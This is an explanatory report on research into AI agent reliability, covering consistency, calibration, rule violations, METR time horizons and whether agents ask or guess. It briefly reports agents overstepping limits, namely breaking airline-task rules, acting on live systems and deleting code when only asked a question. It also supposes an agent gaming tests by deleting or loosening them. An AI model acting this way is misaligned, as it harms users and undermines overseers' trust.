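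Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports pass^5, the share of tasks a model solved five times out of five, for 18 models on routine business tasks. GPT-5.5 did best with 52%, followed by several GPT and Claude models in the high 40s. Toloka, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, misleadingly compares the best result to a coin flip. The tasks that GPT-5.5 solved all five times may be quite safe to delegate, and the figure doesn't show how often it succeeded on the rest.

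The first version of Rabanser and colleagues' study used an incorrect formula for outcome consistency, which gave a score of zero to any task where the runs did not all agree. A task with four successes in five runs scored 0 instead of 0.36. The scores of 30% to 75% in AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, which announced that version, were therefore the shares of tasks on which every run had the same outcome. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the final version uses the formula above.

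The new formula still makes agents look somewhat more consistent than they are when there are only a few runs. An agent that succeeds half the time on a task should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, so its average score would be 0.2. The agent with an 80% chance of success on every task should score 0.36, but its average score from five runs would be about 0.49. Rabanser and colleagues chose the formula to describe the runs they observed, and it does that correctly, but the score is not meant to estimate what would happen over hundreds of runs.

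### How Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models

The final version of the study, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers tested them on two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers.

GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, talking to a customer played by another model and changing bookings in a database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. An earlier study had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Wrong answer keys particularly distort measures of confidence, because an agent that is sure of a correct solution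 will seem overconfident if the benchmark marks it wrong.

Each agent did every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then repeated the tasks with five reworded versions of the instructions, with simulated tool failures, and with changes to the data format. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, read the transcripts and judged whether the agent had broken any rules and, if so, how seriously.

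Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, to remove sampling as a cause of variation, but the reasoning models kept their default settings. GAIA's agents also used the live web, and the simulated customer in τ-bench could word its replies differently between runs. The results therefore describe variation in the whole test setup and don't show how much comes from rounding. The researchers acknowledge that the results may be too favorable for models that people normally run at a higher temperature.

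The researchers used only one harness for each benchmark, and neither was a commercial product such as Claude Code or Codex. The harness can make a large difference. When they checked the GAIA harness, they found that agents could find the correct answers in a file in their folder or in copies of the benchmark online. A missing component also caused every task with an Excel spreadsheet to fail. Such a fault lowers accuracy but raises outcome consistency, since an agent that can't open a file fails every time. The researchers fixed these problems before the final version.

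Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, still listed the same 15 models in late November 2026. The newest was Gemini 3.5 Flash from May, so the results don't cover models released in the second half of the year.

The table shows the lowest, average and highest scores of the 15 agents. All measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Each agent's score is its average across the two benchmarks.

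| Dimension | Measure | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| | Same mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| | Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| | Same use of resources | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | Tool failures | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| | Changed data formats | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| | Reworded instructions | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
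| Predictability | Calibration | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| | Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Safety | Tasks without violations | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| | Mildness of violations | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score. They leave safety out of the score because an average could hide rare but serious harm.

### Consistency and the size of the model

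Consistency is how similar an agent's runs are under the same conditions. GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 for outcome consistency on GAIA, which means that if you compare two of its five runs on a random question, there is about a one in four chance that one succeeded and the other failed. On τ-bench it scored 0.83, and the chance was about one in nine. The airline requests in τ-bench leave less room for variation than the open-ended web research in GAIA, which may explain the difference.

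Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways.

Differences in outcome consistency may partly reflect differences in accuracy. Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA* shows that the weakest agent, which answered only 12.9% of the questions correctly, tied for the highest outcome consistency, at 0.84. It was consistent because it nearly always failed. An agent with such a low success rate can't score below 0.55 on this measure, even if its successes are spread evenly over all the questions, while an agent that succeeds half the time can score 0. Comparing two agents' outcome consistency without also looking at their accuracy is therefore risky.

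This explanation is incomplete, because the measures of an agent's actions don't depend on success in the same way. On GAIA, the agent whose actions were most repeatable in both mix and order answered only 30.8% of the questions correctly. That fits the idea that weaker models have fewer approaches to choose from.

Agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. Some of this gap follows from the definitions, since two runs with the same order of actions must also have the same mix, but runs with the same mix can differ in order. Their use of resources such as money and time also varied widely. GPT-5.5's score of 0.61 on GAIA means that its resource use typically differed from the average by about 50%, so a task that costs $2 on average might easily cost $1 or $3. Costs were harder to predict on more difficult questions.

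### Rewording and tool failures

Robustness compares an agent's accuracy under changed conditions with its normal accuracy. A score of 0.86 for reworded instructions means agents kept 86% of their normal accuracy on average. On GAIA alone, the average was 82%.

The rewording imitated how people type. For example, one version of a question about the population of France's capital asked for the "capital of the country w/ eiffel tower". Such changes reduced accuracy much more than simulated tool failures, after which agents kept 97% of their accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that on GAIA, a slightly different reading of a question can start a different search, and the later steps build on it. An airline request allows fewer valid actions, so a small misreading does less damage.

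But the two tests were not equally hard. The rewording affected every task. The test program triggered a failure in 20% of tool calls, but according to the paper's outline of the code, the program, not the agent, then retried the call up to three times. The retries had a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, so all three would fail 10.5% of the time. If the program worked as outlined, agents would have seen an error in only about 2% of their calls. The high score shows that agents can handle an occasional failure, but it is little evidence of how they would handle a tool that is down for an hour.

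The rewording test may also have made agents look worse than they are. GPT-4o wrote the new versions, and the researchers automatically removed formatting mistakes and very short texts, which would not catch a version that left out a detail such as the number of decimal places in the answer. The results still give users good reason to test an important instruction in more than one wording.

### Confidence before and after GPT-5.5

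Predictability is whether a user can judge an agent's success from its confidence. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. The study scores calibration as 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success. Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

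An agent can be good at estimating its overall success rate but bad at telling its successes from its failures, or the reverse. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70 of 100 tasks and states 70% confidence for every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help the user find the 30 failures. Another agent also succeeds on 70 tasks, but states 40% confidence for each success and 10% for each failure. Its scores are far too low overall, but a user who notices the pattern can find every failure.

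Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, while discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give the figures for two OpenAI models released about four months apart. The table adds their results on GAIA.

| | τ-bench, GPT-5.2 | τ-bench, GPT-5.5 | GAIA, GPT-5.2 | GAIA, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
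| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

On GAIA, accuracy nearly doubled, but outcome consistency hardly changed and discrimination fell slightly. The comparison reflects more than a change of generation, because the study tested this version of GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning. The τ-bench figures come from only 26 tasks, so small differences may be due to chance.

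Rabanser and colleagues think developers may have trained recent models to be less overconfident, but higher accuracy could produce some of the same improvement without such training. An agent that always states 80% confidence is badly overconfident if it succeeds half the time. If a better model raises its success rate to 80%, its calibration becomes perfect, even though it still can't tell which tasks it will fail. This would also explain why discrimination doesn't improve along with calibration.

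Discrimination is the more important measure for deciding which results to check. GPT-5.5's score of 0.76 on GAIA means that a failure had at least as high a confidence rating as a success in about a quarter of comparisons. A user could find more errors by checking the lowest-confidence results first than by checking at random, but should still expect errors among the rest.

The researchers got these ratings by asking the agent after it had finished. Other methods use the model's internal probabilities, which companies usually don't make available, so asking is the most realistic option for most users. But an agent that gives a cautious rating when asked may still write a confident final report.

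### Broken rules and their severity

In the study, safety covers only how often an agent breaks the rules of its task and how much harm this could do. The airline agent, for example, must check a customer's identity, refund the right amount, and get permission before canceling a booking. Skipping the identity check breaks a rule even if the caller is the real customer.

Recent models broke fewer rules than older ones, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 had no violation in 93.6% of cases and GPT-5.2 had none in 94.9%, a difference too small to mean much. At GPT-5.5's rate, an airline handling 1,000 requests a day would have violations in about 64 of them.

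Rabanser and colleagues gave each case with a violation a severity weight of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high). The severity score is 1 minus the average weight. They describe most violations as low to moderate, but GPT-5.5's score of 0.40 on τ-bench corresponds to an average weight of 0.6, which is above medium.

The severity levels may be too mild. GPT-4o rated errors from 0 to 10, and its instructions described ratings from 6 to 8 as high, with examples such as exposing personal data, but the researchers counted this range as medium when they converted ratings into weights. GPT-4o can also misjudge a transcript, and the researchers leave checking its verdicts against human judgment to future work. The safety scores are therefore the study's least certain results, although an unattended agent's violations may be what its user most needs to know about.

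## How errors build up over long tasks

In the simplest model of a long task, every step must succeed, and each step has the same chance of success regardless of what happened before. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would then complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99^100). To complete 90% of such tasks, it would have to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps and can't repair any of them, it succeeds at a 100-step task 37% of the time (0.99^100). If it catches and repairs half of its mistakes, only 0.5% of steps do lasting damage, and the success rate rises to 61% (0.995^100).

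The model assumes that errors are independent, but one mistake often causes others. An agent that misreads the web shop's shipping policy may write the wrong code, then a wrong test, then a wrong report. Suppose 1% of steps still go wrong, but in groups of five that share a cause. A new group then starts at 0.2% of steps, and 82% of 100-step runs contain no error. Two agents with the same error rate per step can therefore complete very different shares of their tasks.

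The 37% figure is also calculated as if every error were permanent. This is too pessimistic for most execution errors, which usually set the agent back only a step or two, but more realistic for errors of judgment. Later steps may build on a bad choice, so it becomes harder to undo the longer it goes unnoticed.

Checking a long task in stages can greatly reduce the work that has to be repeated after errors. Suppose an agent gets 99% of its steps right on a 100-step task and never repairs its own errors, and the user's checks catch every error. If the user checks only at the end and restarts the whole task after each failure, a correct result takes about 273 steps on average. If the user checks every ten steps and repeats only the part that failed, it takes about 111. Real checks miss some errors, so the actual saving is smaller.

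### METR's time horizon

Steps are a poor unit for comparing the length of tasks, because two agents may divide the same work differently. METR instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds on half of its attempts.

METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It normally runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the professionals took. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A ten-hour horizon therefore refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people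 on the tasks they complete.

Horizons have grown quickly. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. By March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. Newsroom America reports that METR added much longer tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

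The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human times were all wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3.

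### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

Most users need an agent to succeed much more than half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate how long a task can be for a given success rate. Ord assumed a constant hazard rate, which means that for every minute of work a person would need, an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing. This is the 100-step model with human minutes in place of steps. If the 50% horizon is h, the chance of completing a task of length t is

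S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

The longest task that the agent completes with probability p is therefore h × log₂(1/p). For an agent with a 10-hour horizon:

- At 80% success, the length is 10 × 0.322, or about 3.2 hours.
- At 99% success, it is 10 × 0.0145, or about 9 minutes.

METR's measurements suggest that agents lose reliability sooner than the formula predicts. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for two OpenAI models. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, compared with a predicted 44. o3 had a 50% horizon of 92 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes, compared with a predicted 80% horizon of 30.

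In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after Gus Hamilton tested a more general formula on METR's data:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task gets longer if k is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values imply for a 10-hour horizon.

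| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 100 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Agents do worse on short tasks and better on very long ones than the constant-hazard model predicts. With k at 0.6, the agent's 80% horizon is about 1.5 hours instead of 3.2, and its 99% horizon is about 30 seconds instead of 9 minutes.

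The 30-second estimate isn't a sound basis for planning, because the data can't establish how long a task can be before the risk of failure exceeds 1%. Ord points out that METR's own type of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

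OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks also fit a falling hazard. If the hazard were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so with a constant hazard they would have completed about 21% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, but they completed 35%. In March, the expected rate for the longer tasks was 5% and the actual rate was 13%. Staff may have handed over only the long tasks that suited the agents, which would also raise the success rates on those tasks.

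### Why longer tasks can seem safer per hour

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling hazard even if the agent doesn't become more reliable as it works. METR's curve can't rule this out because it compares separate tasks of different lengths and doesn't show when each run went wrong.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour on hard tasks and a 10% chance on easy ones. It starts 100 runs of each kind. In the first hour, 60 of the 200 runs fail, or 30%. In the second, 34 of the remaining 140 fail, or 24%, and in the third about 19% do. The hourly failure rate stays the same for each kind of task, but the overall rate falls because easy tasks make up a growing share of the surviving runs.

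METR's results for GPT-5 support this explanation. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had a 50% chance of success, all six runs of a task would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks. The agent's success therefore depends heavily on the particular task, even among tasks of similar length.

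The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take a human 2 minutes and those that take 30. Improving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than improving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in task length.

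METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, with complete instructions and results that a program can score. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons inside AI companies are far shorter. Naam estimates that benchmark trends implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, 133 times the roughly 12 minutes estimated from OpenAI's internal data. But the 26.7-hour figure is Naam's extrapolation from a general capability index, not a METR measurement. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that are impossible for reasons unrelated to length. If an agent lacked access to a necessary file in a fifth of its tasks, short and long alike, its success rate could not exceed 80% even on the shortest ones. Agents probably have shorter horizons in real work, but the factor of 133 is much less certain.

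### What happens to the context window

Length also causes errors because, as a task goes on, the text in the context window becomes a less accurate guide to the work. None of these formulas describes this effect.

The summary that replaces a long conversation can omit important details. In the web shop, it might record that the agent corrected the shipping test but omit the reason, last month's policy change. Nothing in the summary would show that the reason is missing. If the agent later comes across the shipping function, it may mistake the condition it had rightly left alone for a bug and change it. A software fault can also remove text the agent needs, and one such fault removed an agent's earlier reasoning. Users can reduce the risk of such losses by having the agent write important decisions in a file it can reread.

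An instruction from the first message can lose influence even while it remains in the context window, because the window may also hold hundreds of pages of code and command output. When an agent loses track of an earlier decision, as in some of Tang and colleagues' sessions, it isn't always clear from the transcript whether the harness had removed the decision or the model had failed to act on it. Repeating an instruction helps in both cases, but a larger context window helps only if the text was missing.

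Failed attempts cause a different problem because they stay in the agent's context. They can stop the agent from trying the same thing twice, but the agent also builds on the faulty code and the mistaken explanation behind it. It may then keep adjusting a bad repair when starting over would work better. This may explain some of the loops that Meta's monitoring system detected. Starting a new session removes the failed attempts and anything useful the agent learned from them.

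The contents of the context window can also go out of date. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) demonstrates this with an online shop where orders of 100 or more get free shipping. After an agent read this threshold from a file, the researchers lowered it to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When asked whether an order of 60 qualified, the agent answered no. The old file contents were still in its context, and it had not reread the file.

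### SWE-Touch and edits by the user

Users often change files while an agent is working. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of SWE-chat sessions. They then tested how agents handle such changes when they are wrong.

The main test used 200 tasks in which an agent had to repair a fault in a real software project. For almost every task, a separate agent prepared a small, plausible edit that conflicted with the repair. The researchers confirmed that the edit didn't fix the fault and that the correct repair would fail if simply added on top of the edit. When the tested agent reached the relevant code, the test program made the edit and sent a message presenting it as the user's work. It did this up to three times per run.

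The edits lowered the success rate of all nine models, by 7.7 percentage points on average. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Working alone | With conflicting edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% |

The interruption itself did little harm. When the simulated user made small edits that fitted the task, the average for seven models fell by 0.1 points, compared with 7.2 for the same models with conflicting edits. Messages without an edit had no consistent effect. Telling the agents about a conflicting edit didn't reliably help them deal with it, and three of the four models tested did slightly worse with the message. But these messages presented a faulty change as the user's own work, so the result doesn't show that users should avoid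 telling agents about good edits.

Tan and colleagues also examined runs that failed after the user's edit on tasks the model had solved alone. The conflicting behavior was still in the final code in 63.3% of these runs, but in only 17.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's failures. That model more often replaced the user's edit with another incorrect repair.

Tan and colleagues attribute these failures to agents' limited awareness of changes in the files, but some agents may have noticed the edit and deferred to the user. Deferring would be reasonable if the user had changed their mind about what the code should do. In real work the agent could ask the user, but the benchmark scores only the final code.

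The results for longer tasks are less certain. On 25 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, Opus's score fell from 56% to 46% and GPT-5.5's from 64% to 56%, but neither model's score changed on 25 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Each model attempted each task only twice per condition, so Opus's ten-point drop is a difference of five runs out of 50.

### The "hot mess" study

Small random differences have more time to grow during a long task, so failures might vary more from run to run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Hot Mess of AI* as part of a larger question about AI risk. They wanted to know whether capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

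They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is how widely its runs scatter around that average. The study's main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

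For example, an agent's code might pass a certain test in 60 of 100 runs. With a pass counted as 1 and a failure as 0, the average result is 0.6 and the target is 1. The squared bias is 0.4², or 0.16, and the variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The total error is 0.40, so error-incoherence is 0.24 / 0.40, or 60%. For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate. An agent that passes 95% of the time scores 95%, so a high score doesn't mean the agent fails often.

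Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer tasks are usually harder, so the researchers also split each task's runs into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

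Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and slightly more random errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger versions got closer to the target, but their systematic error (bias) fell faster than their random error (variance), so a larger share of the remaining error was random.

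Averaging several answers reduced the random part of the error. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, as statistics predicts, while bias stayed the same. This method works for answering questions, but not for actions such as sending an email, which an agent can't repeat and average.

Longer reasoning is linked to more random errors, but it may not cause them. A run may be long because the agent got into difficulty early and kept trying different ways out. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so the study gives users no reason to choose a lower setting.

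The conclusion about AI risk is less well supported than the measurements. All the tasks with a bias score had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the training goals matched those answers reasonably well. A badly specified goal would add bias, and they acknowledge that this bias could become the main source of error as models improve. A wrong goal and missing knowledge can also each produce the same wrong answer every time, so the measure can't be used to distinguish them.

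Varied results can also come from a consistent goal. An agent that always tries to make the tests pass, whatever the user wanted, might delete a test in one run, loosen it in the next and write correct code in a third. Error-incoherence would count much of this variation as randomness.

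## Guessing, overreaching and breaking stated rules

Many of an agent's mistakes start when the request leaves something out. The agent can guess what is missing, look for it by reading files or running a program, or ask the user. Agents tend to guess too readily, and the guess often looks so reasonable that nobody questions it until the work is done.

### The cost of a guess and the cost of a question

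A guess has no downside if it is right. Investigating takes time, fills the context window, and can only turn up facts that somebody has recorded. Asking the user stops the work until they reply. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* distinguishes missing information that an agent can find by research from questions of preference or intent, which only the user can settle.

*LHAW* (2026), a study of incomplete instructions, states a simple rule: an agent should ask only when the information is worth more than the interruption. Suppose a guess has a probability p of being wrong, a wrong guess costs L, and a question costs c. If the user's answer would settle the matter, asking is better than guessing when

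p × L > c.

Suppose that changing the web shop's shipping price by mistake would leave the owner with five hours of repairs and refunds. An agent that has read only the test and the function might have a 40% chance of being wrong, so guessing would lose the owner two hours on average. Reading the version history takes a minute and might cut the risk to 5%, which lowers the average loss to 15 minutes. Asking the owner a question that takes two minutes to answer is still worthwhile. But if the owner has gone to bed and needs the work by morning, the agent should probably go ahead in a way that is easy to undo.

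The agent doesn't know these numbers, and several things make it more likely to guess. The project's files nearly always contain something that seems to fit the request. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that agents with a vague target inferred a plausible one from the surrounding files and acted on it without confirming. A wrong guess of this kind usually produces no error message. The harness also affects how often an agent asks. The same small OpenAI model asked a question in 31.8% of runs in the Codex harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking.

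Common benchmarks also hide the problem because they give a lucky guess the same score as work based on asking a well-chosen question, as Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) point out in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*.

### Whether agents ask when they should

Trinh and colleagues took 300 software and database tasks and put three to five gaps in each by removing necessary information, making it ambiguous or adding a contradiction. For example, one task asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could ask questions of a simulated colleague, who answered only those that matched a gap. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts.

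| Model | Database, full information | Database, had to ask | Software, full information | Software, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The fall is so steep partly because an agent fails the whole task if it misses one gap. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61.2% of the gaps in the database tasks. At that rate, it would resolve all the gaps in a task with four independent gaps in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would do so at least once 36% of the time, which is close to its actual score. Trinh and colleagues also kept only gaps that agents could almost never get past by guessing. In ordinary work many guesses turn out fine, so these scores don't predict how often a vague request will fail.

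The models failed in different ways. The GPT models seldom detected that anything was missing. Gemini found more of the gaps in the database tasks, but only 35.6% of the questions it asked there matched a gap. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Another model sorted the failures into these patterns, so the patterns are less certain than the scores.

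Which part of a task is missing or unclear also affects whether an agent asks about it. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed different parts of 48 tasks or made them vague, then ran the tasks with five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses. They checked separately whether the agent finished each task and whether it followed the task's rules.

| Information given | Finished | Kept the rules | Both |
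|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Inputs and background missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A missing goal tends to stop the work, but an agent can carry on unhindered when a rule is missing. The last row is a harsh test, because the agents had no way to know some of the rules they broke, and a person might have broken them too. The row for ambiguous rules is a fairer test, because the agents had a hint that a limit existed. They still crossed it in more than half of runs.

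Nobody answered the agents' questions in the experiment, so some runs were unfinished because the agent had sensibly stopped to wait for an answer. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answering by replacing each run that contained a question with the average result for the same task with full information. Estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the rules were missing, because agents rarely asked about rules. Users should therefore state the rules of a task even when they leave other details to the agent.

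Ji and colleagues tested whether danger makes agents more careful. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release, and varied how clearly the request named the action, the target and the possible damage. Agents that acted did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time when the request named a unique target, but only 8.6% of the time when the target was vaguest. Agents were almost as likely to act on a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as on a contained one (65.5%).

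Agents asked questions more often as the target became vaguer, but not consistently more often as the danger increased. Ji and colleagues' explanation is that a vague target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as "Which one?" when three branches fit the description, while a dangerous command with a plausible target does not. The study covered only smaller models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger models may take more account of danger.

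### When to ask

Clarification helps most before the agent has built anything on a wrong assumption. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested agents by supplying missing information at fixed points in a task, whether or not they had asked for it. In one set of tasks with an unclear goal, agents that never learned the goal completed 40% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. This rose to 78% when they learned the goal after 10% of the work, almost as high as with full information from the start. It was 50% when they learned the goal after 30% of the work, and after 70% the information no longer helped.

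Gulati and colleagues conclude that providing missing information about inputs, such as which data source to use, helps until about halfway through a task. Their results give this limited support, since agents given this information 30% of the way through succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 33% for agents that never received it.

On their own, the models asked questions too late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked in 100 sessions.

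Asking before looking at anything doesn't work well either. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a description of a database task but no access to the database, it found 11% of the gaps instead of 61%. Together, the two studies suggest that an agent should first read without changing anything, then ask before its first edit. In the web shop, the agent would ask about the shipping policy after finding the version history but before editing the function or the test.

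### Whether more questions help

*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a program improves when the model first asks the user questions. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol was given short, vague requests for games, small apps and websites. It wrote the program from the request alone, from a requirements document the model had written without help, or from one the model had written after questioning a simulated user.

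| Program | Request alone | Own document | Document after questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.012 | 0.273 | 0.418 |
| Small apps | 0.451 | 0.543 | 0.943 |
| Websites | 0.271 | 0.384 | 0.659 |

Writing down the requirements helped even without new information, and asking the user helped further. Real users would probably see a smaller gain from asking, because Chen and colleagues reconstructed the simulated user's requirements from the source benchmarks' materials, including scoring guides and test cases. The simulated user could therefore reveal much of what would be scored, much of which a real user may not have thought about.

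Most of the questions also failed to clarify a requirement. About 20% of GPT-5.6 Sol's questions did, and the share fell to 8% when the user gave vague replies, although the model kept asking for 14 or 15 rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped after two or three rounds, and a third of its questions were useful, but its documents matched the user's requirements only half as well as GPT-5.6 Sol's. So asking for more rounds may help, at least with a simulated user who never loses patience. Even without asking anything, though, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the best documents, so its questions don't fully explain its better results.

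*Asking What Matters* (2026) found that extra questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result, because irrelevant answers clutter the context. Users could more easily answer questions about behavior they can observe. For example, a shop owner can say whether an order of exactly €50 should ship free, but may not know whether the function needs "greater than" or "greater than or equal to".

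*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. It found that 57% wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code.

### Overreach and needless stopping

In the same survey, 51% of developers reported stepping in because an agent had changed more than they requested. As in Tang and colleagues' sessions, this often happens when the agent treats a question as an order. Orchid (2026), in *You'll need nerves of steel to work with AI agents*, describes asking an agent why a certain function was there. The agent agreed that the function wasn't needed, deleted it and edited many other files. When Orchid asked why it had done that, the agent agreed again and put the function back, without ever answering the original question.

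This misreading has some basis, because a reviewer who asks "Why is this here?" often does want the thing removed. But the agent should answer first, since a mistaken deletion may undo an hour of review and an unwanted answer takes only a few seconds to read. Orchid, who mostly uses the inexpensive model Composer 2.5, now turns off editing before asking a question or tells the agent not to delete anything.

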